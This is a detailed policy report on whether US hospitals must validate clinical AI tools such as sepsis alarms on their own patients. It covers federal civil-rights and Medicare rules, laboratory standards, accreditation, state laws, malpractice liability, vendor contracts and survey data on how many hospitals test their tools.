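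How much the July rule weakens the duty depends on the tool. A tool that uses race as an input treats patients differently because of their race, so HHS can object without relying on disparate impact. The duty to identify such tools is therefore largely unchanged. The rule matters more for tools that produce unequal results without using race, such as the billing example or the oximeter. Section 1557 relies on laws other than Title VI for sex, age and disability, so the rule doesn't directly affect protections for those traits, although the goal of the executive order is to eliminate disparate-impact liability in all contexts as far as possible.

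Hospitals still have some reason to compare a tool's results across racial groups. HHS will continue to consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it decides whether discrimination was intentional, so a hospital that found a large gap and ignored it could be in a worse position than one that acted. But if a hospital set a lower alert threshold for Black patients to catch more of their sepsis cases, HHS might now treat this as the kind of race-based decision that the July rule is meant to discourage. Retraining the tool to work better for everyone would be legally safer, though it takes more data and skill.

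A federal court in Mississippi left section 92.210 in place when it struck down parts of the 2024 regulations concerning gender identity in October 2025. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) does not list the section among the vacated parts, and HHS states that the other provisions remain in force. No proposal to amend or repeal section 92.210 appears to be pending.

### Medicare's conditions for hospitals

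Gayed counts about 4,700 hospitals certified under Medicare's Conditions of Participation, plus about 1,400 critical access hospitals, which are small, mostly rural, and subject to their own similar conditions. State inspectors usually check compliance on CMS's behalf, unless the hospital relies on accreditation.

The condition on quality, 42 CFR 482.21, requires a hospital to run an ongoing, data-driven program to improve care across all its departments, including contracted services. The hospital must track quality indicators, prioritise high-risk, high-volume or problem-prone areas, analyse the causes of medical errors and harm to patients, and check whether its remedies worked. A sepsis alarm that scores every adult patient is both high-volume and high-risk, so a hospital would have trouble justifying a quality program that ignored it.

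But the hospital chooses what to measure. Under the same condition, its governing body, usually a board of trustees, decides how often to collect data and in how much detail. The board could order a silent trial of every new predictive tool, or decide that counting sepsis deaths each quarter is enough. The condition also lets a hospital count a new information technology system as one of its improvement projects, which doesn't have to show measurable improvement in patients' health at first. CMS wrote that clause long before the current AI tools, but a hospital could cite it if an inspector asked for early proof that a new tool helps.

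Under 42 CFR 482.12, a hospital's governing body is legally responsible for the hospital and must ensure that contractors provide their services safely and effectively. This plainly covers an outside company whose radiologists read scans for the hospital, but it is less clear that a licence for AI software counts as a contracted service.

Standing orders let nurses start tests or treatment before a doctor has seen the patient. Under 42 CFR 482.24, a hospital may use them only if its medical, nursing and pharmacy leaders have approved them, they are consistent with national guidelines, and the same leaders regularly review whether they remain useful and safe. If a standing order lets a nurse draw blood when a patient's sepsis score is high, the review has to cover that order. The leaders could hardly judge whether the order is still useful without knowing how often the score is right.

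### What an inspector could ask

If a patient dies of sepsis after the alarm did not sound, and the family complains to the state, an inspector could ask whether the hospital analysed the death, whether it considered the alarm as a cause, and what it changed afterwards. The inspector could also ask who approved the alarm, what staff must do when it sounds, whether they do it, and what information the board has received about it.

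A hospital that had tested the tool locally could answer most of these questions from its records. A hospital that hadn't might still pass if it could show that it analyzed the death thoroughly and responded sensibly. The inspector can cite a hospital only for breaking a condition, and no condition mentions an AUC, a silent trial or a minimum share of correct alerts. An inspector could cite a hospital for not investigating a known failure, but would find it hard to support a citation for not validating the tool before launch from the text of the conditions.

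After a finding, the hospital normally submits a plan to correct the problem. If the violation is serious and the hospital doesn't fix it, CMS can stop its Medicare payments, typically after about 90 days, or 23 days if patients are in immediate danger. Few hospitals could survive long without those payments, so they take even vague conditions seriously. But because the penalty is so severe, CMS is unlikely to impose it on a hospital for failing to test one piece of software.

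None of the conditions deals specifically with AI. Holland & Knight's *Federal AI Legislation and Regulation*, which tracks federal action up to March 2026, lists several CMS measures on AI, mostly about insurers' coverage decisions, but no condition for hospitals. As Gayed describes it, CMS's November 5 proposal would not add one either.

CMS has shown that it can require hospitals to analyse their own data. In 2024 it adopted a requirement, due to start on January 1, 2027, for hospitals that deliver babies to analyse their quality data by patient group and work on the disparities they find. A similar requirement for predictive tools would create a federal duty to monitor them locally. The November proposal would repeal the obstetric requirement, and CMS estimates that the repeal would save hospitals $18.8 million a year. CMS has acknowledged that it can't finish the repeal before January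 1, so hospitals may have to start complying in the meantime.

### What a laboratory must show

Hospital laboratories already have the kind of testing duty that hospitals lack for AI. The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), which CMS enforces, cover nearly every U.S. laboratory that tests samples from patients. Under 42 CFR 493.1253, a laboratory must check the performance of a new test before reporting any patient's result, even if the FDA has cleared the test and the laboratory uses it as the manufacturer intended. CLIA exempts simple tests with a low risk of error, such as urine dipsticks, from this requirement.

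The regulation asks for more if the laboratory changes a cleared test, develops its own, or uses one whose manufacturer gives no performance figures.

| Characteristic | What it means | Cleared test, unchanged | Changed or in-house test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How close results are to the true value | Show results comparable to the manufacturer's | Establish |
| Precision | How closely repeated measurements agree | Show results comparable to the manufacturer's | Establish |
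| Reportable range | The lowest and highest values the test can measure reliably | Show results comparable to the manufacturer's | Establish |
| Reference interval | The range of normal values | Verify that the manufacturer's range suits the laboratory's patients | Establish |
| Analytical sensitivity | The smallest amount the test can detect | Not required | Establish |
| Analytical specificity | Whether other substances distort the result | Not required | Establish |

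For a changed or in-house test, the laboratory must also establish any other characteristic the test needs to work properly. In every case, it must keep a record of the checks.

For example, to test the accuracy of a new machine that measures potassium in blood, staff might run a few dozen patients' samples on both the old machine and the new one and compare the results. They would then measure the same sample repeatedly over several days to test precision, and measure samples with known low and high concentrations to test the range. The regulation doesn't say how many samples are enough, so the laboratory's director has to decide.

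A common way to check the reference interval is to test 20 healthy local people and accept the manufacturer's range if no more than two of their results fall outside it. Such a range normally covers 95% of healthy people. If that holds locally, the range will pass about 92% of the time. If 20% of healthy local people have results outside the range, it will still pass about 21% of the time. The check is cheap and catches large errors but can miss smaller ones.

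### How far the comparison with AI carries

A laboratory has to show that a potassium test works on site even if the FDA has cleared it. Cleared software for reading scans goes through the same kind of federal review, so the laboratory rule undermines the argument that clearance makes a local check redundant. The check on the reference interval is especially close to local validation, because it exists on the premise that a manufacturer's cut-off may not suit a particular laboratory's patients. The alert threshold for Epic's sepsis score raised the same concern.

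The stricter standard for changed and in-house laboratory tests would also suit clinical AI. A hospital that installs a cleared tool unchanged would check that it gets results similar to the vendor's, while a hospital that retrains a tool or builds its own would have to establish the tool's performance itself. The same requirement would apply to a readmission score that comes with no performance figures. Under present law, an in-house laboratory test largely falls outside FDA device review but still has to meet the stricter CLIA standard, whereas an in-house AI tool can in practice go without FDA review and doesn't have to meet any equivalent standard.

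CLIA doesn't apply to most AI tools, because it covers the examination of material from the human body. A sepsis score may use a potassium result, but it analyses a number that the laboratory has already reported. Software that helps a laboratory read tissue slides, however, may count as part of the laboratory's test, and the laboratory would then have to verify it.

The comparison is weakest on what the laboratory has to prove. It must show that its potassium machine measures potassium correctly, but not that a high result predicts anything about the patient's health. A rule for predictive tools modelled closely on CLIA might require only that the software calculate its score correctly from the hospital's data. That would catch a wrongly linked data field or a result in the wrong unit, but not a correctly calculated score that predicts sepsis badly, which is what Michigan found.

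Testing the prediction itself takes far more work. A laboratory can buy samples with known concentrations and finish most of its checks within days, but a hospital has to find enough patients who had the outcome the tool predicts. If 2% of patients develop sepsis, it takes about 1,000 patients to find 20 cases. If a tool catches 16 of those 20, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. If it catches the same share of 200 cases, the range narrows to 74% to 85%, but finding that many cases takes about 10,000 patients.

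Laboratories also have people and routines for this work that most hospitals lack for AI. Each laboratory has a director who is personally responsible for verifying its tests, and its staff normally run control samples each day they test patients. For many tests, an outside body regularly sends samples whose correct values the laboratory doesn't know, then checks its results. A hospital that had to verify its predictive tools in the same way would need to make someone responsible for doing so. It would also have no outside body to send it standard sets of patient records with known outcomes for checking a sepsis score.

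## Accreditation, state law and malpractice

Accreditors, state legislatures and courts can also push hospitals to test AI tools on their own patients. So far, accreditors have recommended this testing but not required it, and the main state laws require disclosure and review by a clinician instead. A court could find a hospital negligent for using a tool it never tested, but none appears to have done so.

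### What the Joint Commission and CHAI recommend

In September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published what the National Law Review calls the first formal AI framework from a U.S. accrediting body. It covers clinical tools and also administrative ones, such as billing software. Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* has seven elements:

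1. **AI policies and governance structures:** written rules, people responsible for AI, and regular reports to the board.
2. **Patient privacy and transparency:** protecting patients' data and, when appropriate, telling them that AI affects their care.
3. **Data security and data use protections:** encryption, access controls, and contracts that limit what vendors do with data.
4. **Ongoing quality monitoring:** regular checks on how tools perform.
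5. **Voluntary, blinded reporting of AI safety-related events:** sharing errors with an independent body without naming the hospital.
6. **Risk and bias assessment:** looking for risks and biases before and after launch.
7. **Education and training:** teaching staff how to use each tool and what its limits are.

The fourth and sixth elements address local validation, though no element is devoted to it. Under the fourth, a hospital should ask the vendor before buying a tool how it was tested and whether the vendor will tune or validate it on a sample representative of where it will be used. Under the sixth, on risk and bias, the hospital should find out whether algorithms have been tested for the populations they serve and "ensure they are appropriately tuned and/or tested on local data".

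The guidance goes further than the FDA's advice on decision support software, which recommends only that makers describe their data and validation results. But its "and/or" wording lets a hospital tune a tool without testing it. It also doesn't specify an accuracy measure, number of patients or minimum result. A five-month silent trial would follow the guidance, and a vendor's short report on a sample of the hospital's records arguably would too.

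Joint Commission and CHAI give more detailed advice on monitoring. They say hospitals should name the people responsible, validate and test tools regularly, compare outputs with known values, look at relevant outcomes, build a dashboard and report continuing errors to leaders and vendors. They also say hospitals should check tools that inform or drive clinical decisions more often than those that help with paperwork. A vendor can do some of this work, and they advise hospitals to settle who does what when negotiating the contract.

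*Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, a law firm's summary by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, describes the guidance as non-binding and voluntary. Some commentary wrongly calls it an accreditation requirement. The guidance uses "must" in a few places, including a passage on documenting risks and biases, but a hospital doesn't fail an accreditation inspection for ignoring it.

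### The playbooks and the certificate

In 2026, CHAI turned the guidance into more detailed playbooks, developed with more than 100 health care organisations. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists eight topics: policy, organisational structure, resources, management of a tool over its life, risk and impact assessments, data management, outside suppliers, and training and feedback. The playbooks set baseline controls, but each hospital interprets them for its own circumstances.

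Days later, the Joint Commission launched its promised voluntary certificate, Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare. Organisations can apply even if the Joint Commission doesn't accredit them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. The standards cover governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring and validation, and transparency and training. Olsen (2026) reports in *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?* that the Joint Commission designed the program to suit small rural clinics as well as major health systems.

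The certificate covers the organisation and doesn't validate any of its tools. Reviewers may look for written policies on permitted and prohibited uses, a plan for finding and reducing bias, and staff training, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026). The standards also cover validation, so a hospital with no process for it would presumably have trouble qualifying. But a hospital with a sound process could still be using an inaccurate sepsis score that its committee hasn't reviewed yet.

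In July 2026, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), New Jersey's largest health network, announced that it was the first to earn the certificate. It described "rigorous evaluation and ongoing monitoring" of its AI tools, but the announcement didn't include accuracy figures or the number of tools the network had tested on its own patients. The certificate doesn't seem to require publishing such results, so patients and other hospitals can't use it to judge a particular tool.

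### What accreditation inspectors score

The Joint Commission's accreditation manual breaks each standard into "elements of performance", the individual requirements that inspectors score. None of them appears to mention AI. The Joint Commission revised the manual substantially for January 2026, but Joint Commission (2025) told hospitals that it had introduced "no new concepts". It rewrote the elements tied to Medicare's Conditions of Participation using the wording of the federal regulations, which don't mention AI. It also eliminated 48% of those elements for hospitals and 46% for critical access hospitals.

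An accreditor's inspector, like a state inspector, can still ask about a predictive tool under general quality and safety requirements. The Joint Commission could also set stricter standards than Medicare's without waiting for CMS, because Medicare lets accreditors do so. The National Law Review expects the AI guidance to inform future accreditation. It may, but a scored standard on local testing doesn't seem likely soon, because the Joint Commission has just cut its requirements and put its AI standards in a separate, optional program.

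URAC, another accreditor of many kinds of health care organisations, planned to launch its Health Care AI Accreditation in the third quarter of 2025, according to Healthcare Innovation's *The Joint Commission, CHAI Partner on AI Best Practices, Certification* (2025). Gaikwad's *Under the Microscope* (2026) is a favourable account of going through the program. URAC is not one of the accreditors whose hospital inspections Medicare accepts, so a hospital can skip the program without risking its Medicare payments.

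On December 2, 2026, the American College of Radiology launched a program that will evaluate how radiology facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI. It will start with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*), which is too few to change general practice soon. Radiology is a sensible place to start, because most FDA-authorised AI devices are for radiology and a department can compare their findings with its radiologists' reports.

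### What state laws require

A state could use its power over hospitals to require local testing. Texas, California and Colorado have passed some of the most discussed AI laws that affect hospitals.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duty relevant to hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 1188 | In force since September 1, 2025 | Practitioners who use AI for diagnosis must review the records it creates and tell patients they use it |
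| Texas HB 149 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Providers must tell patients when they use AI in their care |
| California AB 3030 | In force since January 1, 2025 | Messages about a patient's health that generative AI writes must carry a notice, unless a licensed professional reviews them |
| California AB 489 | In force since January 1, 2026 | AI products must not imply that they hold a health care licence |
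| Colorado SB 24-205 | Start postponed to June 30, 2026; narrower replacement due on January 1, 2027 | The original act required risk management and impact assessments for high-risk AI |

Disclosure is the most common duty. Under HB 149, a Texas hospital must tell a patient that it is using AI no later than the day treatment begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. Patients can then ask questions, but few could tell from the notice whether a readmission score is accurate. The hospital could also give the same notice whether or not it had tested the tool.

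Clinician review does more to protect patients, but it can't replace a test. A doctor who reads an AI scribe's draft can correct a wrong dose before it enters the record. With an alarm, the doctor sees only the alerts that sound. If the alarm misses two-thirds of sepsis cases, as Epic's first model did at Michigan, checking alerts won't reveal the missed patients. To find them, someone has to count all the patients who developed sepsis, including those the tool didn't flag.

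California's AB 3030 gives hospitals a reason to choose human review over testing the software. If a nurse reads and approves an AI-written message about a test result, the hospital can leave out the notice that AI wrote it. The hospital gets no similar exemption for showing that the software's messages are accurate.

Colorado's original act came closest to requiring an assessment by the hospital itself. It would have required organisations that use AI for important decisions, including decisions on access to health care, to assess each high-risk system every year. The assessment would have had to cover the risk of discrimination, the measures used to evaluate performance and the plan for monitoring. But a hospital could probably have relied on the vendor's figures, and the act exempted many tools with FDA clearance and some recommendations that a clinician has to act on.

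The legislature postponed the act in 2025, and in 2026 lawmakers turned to a narrower replacement focused on notices and human review of unfavourable decisions. Even the original version dealt mainly with discrimination, so it would have had the same gap as the federal civil rights rule. California's privacy rules also require some businesses to assess the risks of automated decisions, but they have little effect on hospitals because the privacy law exempts nonprofit organisations and most patient records.

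ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* says states "like California and Colorado" have enacted or proposed AI laws that include testing protocols. That description covers both laws and bills, and requiring developers to test, or requiring tests for bias, is different from requiring hospitals to test accuracy. No state appears to have passed a law in 2026 requiring hospitals in general to measure a clinical tool's accuracy on their own patients before using it. The subject has not been central to state debates either. An older brief on state policy by the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest U.S. doctors' group, focused on insurers' use of AI, transparency and doctors' liability.

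### Federal attempts to override state laws

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision.

In the December 2025 order that set up the Justice Department task force, President Trump also told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that it considers too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that have them. He criticised Colorado's act by name and asked White House advisers to draft a bill that would override conflicting state laws.

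Congress has not passed such a bill, and no court appears to have struck down any of the Texas or California laws in the table. The pressure may make other states more cautious about imposing new duties, including a duty to test. An override aimed at AI laws would probably not affect malpractice law, because it applies to careless treatment of any kind.

### How a negligence claim would work

To win a malpractice case, a patient has to prove that the doctor or hospital owed a duty of care and fell short of the standard of care, and that this caused an injury that led to losses. The standard of care is roughly what a reasonably careful professional would have done in the same situation. Both sides usually call expert witnesses to explain what that was.

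A hospital is normally liable for mistakes by its employees, such as a nurse who ignores an alarm. In many states it can also be liable for its own failures, such as keeping unsafe equipment or not having adequate policies. A claim that a hospital never tested its AI would mostly concern the hospital's own failures, because an individual nurse or doctor can't run a silent trial.

NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a presentation from a provider of malpractice insurance for nurses, describes a hypothetical patient, Mr. Park, whose hospital monitors him with an AI tool called VitalSign. His baseline vital signs are unusual because of his illnesses and recent surgery. He develops sepsis, which is severe by the time his nurse notices and calls a doctor, and he dies. The presentation asks whether the nurse should have watched him more closely, whether the hospital should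 have told nurses to use the tool only as a supplement to their usual screening, and what the hospital told nurses about the tool's performance.

A local test bears on those last two questions. If the hospital had found that VitalSign often missed sepsis after surgery, it could have warned nurses on surgical wards or kept their usual checks in place. Without a test, it could tell them only what the vendor had claimed. Mr. Park's family could argue that a careful hospital would have found out about the problem before relying on the tool.

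The hospital could reply that most careful hospitals don't run such tests. Courts give a lot of weight to normal professional practice in medical cases, so this defence is strong while local testing is uncommon, but it isn't always enough. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case outside medicine, tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. A federal appeals court held the tugs' owner responsible even though most tugs didn't carry radios, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A patient's lawyer could make the same argument about local testing, particularly against a large hospital that already has the data and analysts to do it.

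### Guidance as evidence of the standard of care

*Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital*, an influential 1965 Illinois case, suggests how a court might treat the Joint Commission's guidance. A patient lost part of his leg after a doctor put it in a cast that was too tight. The hospital argued that the jury should judge it only by the customary practice of hospitals in the area. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the jury could also consider accreditation standards, state licensing regulations and the hospital's own bylaws as evidence, though not conclusive proof, of what the hospital should have done.

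The AI guidance would be weaker evidence, because it is voluntary and its advice on local data is loosely worded. A judge might keep it from the jury, and the rules on this differ between states. If the judge admitted it, the patient's lawyer could use it to show that a leading accreditor thought testing on local data was sensible and feasible. The hospital would point out that, under the same guidance, organisations should scale their efforts to their risks and resources.

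A hospital's own policy could be more damaging. A hospital might promise, perhaps to earn the new certificate, a silent trial for every tool that affects treatment. If it then skips the trial for a sepsis alarm, an injured patient's lawyer can argue that the hospital fell short of what it considered safe. A hospital should therefore promise only the tests it has the staff to run.

Testing creates a similar risk if the hospital finds a problem and does nothing. If a hospital reported that an alarm missed most cases and then used it as normal for six months, that would look worse to a jury than having no report. Federal and state laws keep some internal safety reviews out of court, but the protection depends on how the hospital conducts the review and where the case is heard. Avoiding tests for fear of bad results would be a poor strategy, because problems the hospital could have fixed would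 keep harming patients, and each injury could lead to a claim.

### Proving that a test would have helped

Even if a jury agreed that a hospital should have tested its tool, the patient would have to prove that the failure to test caused the injury. The patient would need to show that a test would have revealed the problem, that the hospital would have acted on the result, and that this action would probably have prevented the harm.

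A patient whose sepsis was missed could find it difficult to prove that local testing would have made a difference. In the Michigan figures, Epic's first sepsis model caught about 33 of every 100 patients with sepsis and missed 67. Suppose a test would have led the hospital to use a better alarm that caught 60, including the same 33. That alarm would have caught 27 of the 67 missed patients, or about 40%. Courts usually require proof that something was more likely than not, so without other evidence, one of those patients could not prove that the better alarm would have caught their sepsis. The patient would also have to prove that earlier treatment would have saved them. Some states allow a claim for losing a chance of recovery, which would help such a patient.

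A claim would be easier to prove if almost any local test would have found the fault, for example if the hospital had connected the alarm to the wrong laboratory field, so that it never sounded for anyone. The patient would still have to show that an alert would have changed the treatment.

### The cases so far

Courts have decided few cases about clinical AI, and no court appears to have ruled on whether a hospital must test a tool on its own patients. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) reports that AI is entering medicine faster than the law can adapt, and that the standard of care may eventually include using it.

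The closest example is a wrongful death case over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, which reached the Alabama Supreme Court in 2023. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer wasn't held liable because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The decision helps vendors who write similar licences, but it doesn't settle whether the organisation that used the tool should have tested it, and courts in other states don't have to follow it.

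Patients can also sue a tool's maker for selling a defective product. FDA clearance through the 510(k) route, which most AI devices have taken, generally doesn't block such a suit, while premarket approval often does. Courts disagree on whether software counts as a product. A patient's lawyer is more likely to focus on the hospital and the doctor when the maker is harder to sue.

### Who should answer for what

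AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* describes an analysis of malpractice rules which found that the safest way for doctors to use AI is to confirm what they already planned to do, because the law protects doctors who follow the standard of care. A doctor who follows an unusual recommendation, such as a higher drug dose, takes a greater legal risk if the patient is harmed, even if the tool is right more often than doctors are. Good results from a hospital's own test could make that choice easier to defend, but one hospital's test wouldn't by itself change the standard of care.

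Professional bodies have disagreed about how much blame doctors should bear. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license doctors, published principles that place most of the responsibility on the doctor. The AMA's Jesse Ehrenfeld objected in Law360 and argued for shared liability. In the same article, Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen suggested that some liability should fall on hospital systems that buy and implement AI poorly. A hospital that uses a tool without checking that it works on its own patients would be a natural example.

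In an issue brief released on October 29, 2026 (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*), the AMA gives separate responsibilities to doctors, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. According to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, the AMA argues that doctors shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of a tool's development and deployment is outside their control. That argument applies well to local validation, because a doctor usually can't choose the threshold of a hospital-wide alarm or obtain the data to test it.

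Bettelheim reports that the AMA adopted a policy in November calling for laws to protect doctors when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. The AMA also wants laws that make AI companies carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance data. It thinks hospitals should be responsible for harmful errors caused by AI products they require staff to use.

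The policy isn't law, and the AMA has an interest in moving liability away from its members. But if legislators adopted it, hospitals would have a strong financial reason to test any tool they make compulsory. Hospitals generally prefer to put the duty to monitor on developers and vendors, because they find it hard to spot flaws in software whose workings they can't see. That is a fair objection to making a hospital explain a tool's errors, but a weaker one to making it count them, since a silent trial needs only the tool's outputs and the patients' outcomes.

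### How contracts shift the risk

A contract between a hospital and a vendor doesn't normally stop an injured patient from suing either of them, since the patient never signed it. It mainly determines which of the two ends up paying. The key term is indemnification, a promise by one party to cover the other's losses from certain claims. A hospital might ask the vendor to pay if faulty software injures a patient, while the vendor might ask the hospital to pay if staff misuse it.

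ArentFox Schiff says vendors may resist broad promises of this kind, and advises both sides to state who covers claims about biased algorithms. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's October brief also criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses. A clause that favours the vendor could leave a hospital paying for errors in software it did not help design.

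Many software contracts also cap what the vendor has to pay, often at the fees for a set period. Suppose a hospital pays $250,000 a year for a sepsis alarm, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. If the hospital settles a patient's claim for $4 million, it can recover at most $250,000 from the vendor, even if the software was entirely at fault. The hospital or its insurer has to cover the other $3.75 million. A low cap makes a broad indemnity worth little, so a hospital has to negotiate the two together.

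A contract can also create a duty to test where public law does not. A vendor may make its promises conditional on the hospital validating the tool before launch, installing updates or using the recommended settings. A hospital that accepts a validation term and skips the test could lose the protection of those promises. Hospitals with such a term should therefore make sure that they have the staff and data to do the test, or that the vendor will do it.

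The hospital can ask for terms in return, such as a silent trial before the first payment or a guaranteed level of accuracy. The Joint Commission and CHAI suggest that data agreements also settle who has rights to local performance data, which matters if the hospital wants to publish its results or show them to another vendor. If the tool got worse after an update, the hospital could use the results of its first test to support a claim that the vendor had broken its guarantee.

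## How many hospitals test, and what testing costs

No general rule requires local validation, so each hospital decides whether to do it. Most hospitals that use predictive tools report having checked at least some of them on their own data, but there are no national figures on how good those checks were. Few organisations have published what a test costs. Small hospitals may also have too few patients to get a clear answer, which money can't easily fix.

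### The survey behind most of the figures

Almost all the national figures come from a yearly information technology survey by the American Hospital Association (AHA), the main trade group for hospitals. ONC funds the survey and describes its method in a data brief, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). The AHA sends the survey to the chief executive of every U.S. hospital and asks that whoever knows most about the hospital's health IT answer it, typically the chief information officer. Among non-federal general hospitals, 58% responded in 2023 and 51% in 2024.

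The analysts give extra weight to answers from the kinds of hospital that respond less often, based on traits such as size, ownership and region. Weighting can't correct for traits they don't measure. If hospitals with active AI programs were more likely to complete the questionnaire than similar hospitals without them, the results would overstate how much testing hospitals do.

The best-known figures come from an analysis of the 2023 survey by Paige Nong and four colleagues, published in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. About 65% of the 2,425 hospitals in the analysis used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, where Nong works. Of the hospitals using models, 61% had checked their accuracy on their own data. Only 44% had checked for bias, meaning whether a model works less well for some groups of patients, according to the Association of Health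 Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*.

Some of the other 39% had probably tested at least one model for accuracy. Chang and colleagues used the same survey and found that 63% of hospitals using models had checked all or most of them for accuracy in 2023, and another 17% had checked some or a few. For bias, the shares were 44% and 29%. The figures from Nong's team closely match the "all or most" shares, so they seem to count only hospitals that tested all or most of their models.

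### Results for 2023 and 2024

The table shows Chang and colleagues' results for hospitals that used predictive tools. The AHA first asked about checks after launch in 2024.

| Check on the hospital's own data | Year | All or most tools | Some or few tools | Any tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2023 | 63% | 17% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 2024 | 71% | 11% | 82% |
| Bias | 2023 | 44% | 29% | 73% |
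| Bias | 2024 | 57% | 17% | 74% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 2024 | 58% | 20% | 79% |

The share of hospitals that did any testing barely changed between the two years, but the share that tested most of their tools grew, with the largest increase in testing for bias.

Very few hospitals said they did no testing. In 2024, 15% of hospitals using these tools answered "don't know" for accuracy, 21% for bias and 18% for monitoring, which leaves about 3% to 5% that answered "none". The "don't know" answers are worrying because they came from the person who was supposed to know most about the hospital's software. At some of these hospitals, a department may have tested the tools without telling the IT office, but at others probably nobody tested them.

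A second analysis of the 2024 survey gives somewhat lower figures. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that 66% of hospitals using models had tested most or all of them for accuracy, 53% had tested most or all for bias, and 53% monitored most or all after launch. This analysis covered a wider group of hospitals, including those whose models weren't connected to the health record. Most hospitals using models did either all three checks (about 47%) or none of them (33%) for most of their models.

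Chang and colleagues also report who was accountable for evaluating the tools. The most common answer was a committee or task force for predictive models (66%), followed by department leaders (60%), a committee for decision support in general (56%), a senior executive (55%) and IT staff (41%). Hospitals could choose several answers, and 74% did, while 3% chose none. Some overlap is sensible, because judging a sepsis alarm takes both a data analyst and a doctor. But 38% of hospitals named four or five accountable parties, and the survey doesn't show whether any of those parties had time set aside to run a test.

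### Which hospitals test less

The gaps between kinds of hospital are large. The first column of figures in the table shows the share of all hospitals that used predictive tools in 2024. The other columns cover only the hospitals that used them, and appear to show the share that checked all or most of their tools, since the figures fit the overall "all or most" results.

| Type of hospital | Used predictive tools | Tested accuracy | Tested for bias | Monitored after launch |
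|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 100 to 399 beds | 80% | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 81% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Critical access | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| Nonprofit | 80% | 72% | 55% | 56% |
| For-profit | 69% | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
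| Part of a health system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Epic customer | 90% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Customer of another record vendor | 50% | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Whether a hospital tests its tools depends more on belonging to a health system than on size. A small hospital in a large system can rely on the system's analysts, while an independent hospital has to find its own. The gap grew between 2023 and 2024. Among hospitals that used these tools, the share that tested most of them for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% in health systems and fell from 44% to 41% at independent hospitals. The share also fell slightly at government-owned hospitals and at those that didn't use Epic, so the national improvement came from hospitals that were already ahead.

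The for-profit figures look too uniform to take at face value. In 2023, 85% of for-profit users reported testing for accuracy and 85% for bias, while every other group reported far less testing for bias. Many for-profit hospitals belong to a few large chains, so one head office may have given the same answers for dozens of hospitals.

Independent hospitals are less likely than hospitals in health systems to test their predictive tools, but they are also less likely to use any. About 22% of independent hospitals used predictive tools without reporting that they had tested most of them for accuracy (59% of the 37% that used any). For hospitals in health systems, the figure was about 21% (24% of the 86% that used any). These rough estimates count "don't know" as not testing. They suggest that untested tools are about as common in system hospitals as in independent ones. Because health systems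 treat far more people, most patients affected by an untested tool are probably in system hospitals.

Money and in-house skill seem to explain much of the gap. Hospitals with higher profit margins reported local testing more often, as did those that built their own tools rather than relying on a record vendor's, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. The tools that hospitals are least likely to test are also the most common. Chang and colleagues found that 80% of users had tools from their record vendor in 2024, while 50% had built some themselves.

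Epic's customers are a partial exception, since they get many tools from Epic but test more than other vendors' customers do. They may simply be larger and richer on average. Epic also advises them to validate its tools locally, which may make some difference.

### What hospitals mean by testing

The AHA asks what share of a hospital's predictive models "have been evaluated using data from your hospital or health system". The words "or health system" matter for the 71% of hospitals that belong to one, because a small hospital can truthfully count a sepsis score as evaluated even if its system tested the score only at the main teaching hospital. At Mass General Brigham, the two smallest hospitals had so few sepsis cases that the tool could have failed at both and barely changed the overall accuracy figure.

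The AHA also doesn't ask when hospitals tested a tool, so its survey can't show how many test before use. A hospital that first measured a tool two years after launch gives the same answer as one that ran a silent trial beforehand. The AHA doesn't ask who ran the test, how many patients it covered, how the hospital defined the outcome, or what the results were, so a hospital that asked its vendor for a one-page report on 200 past patients would count the same as Mass General Brigham.

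The survey has no question about whether a test ever led a hospital to reject a tool or change a threshold. A hospital that found a tool useless and kept using it would still count as having tested it.

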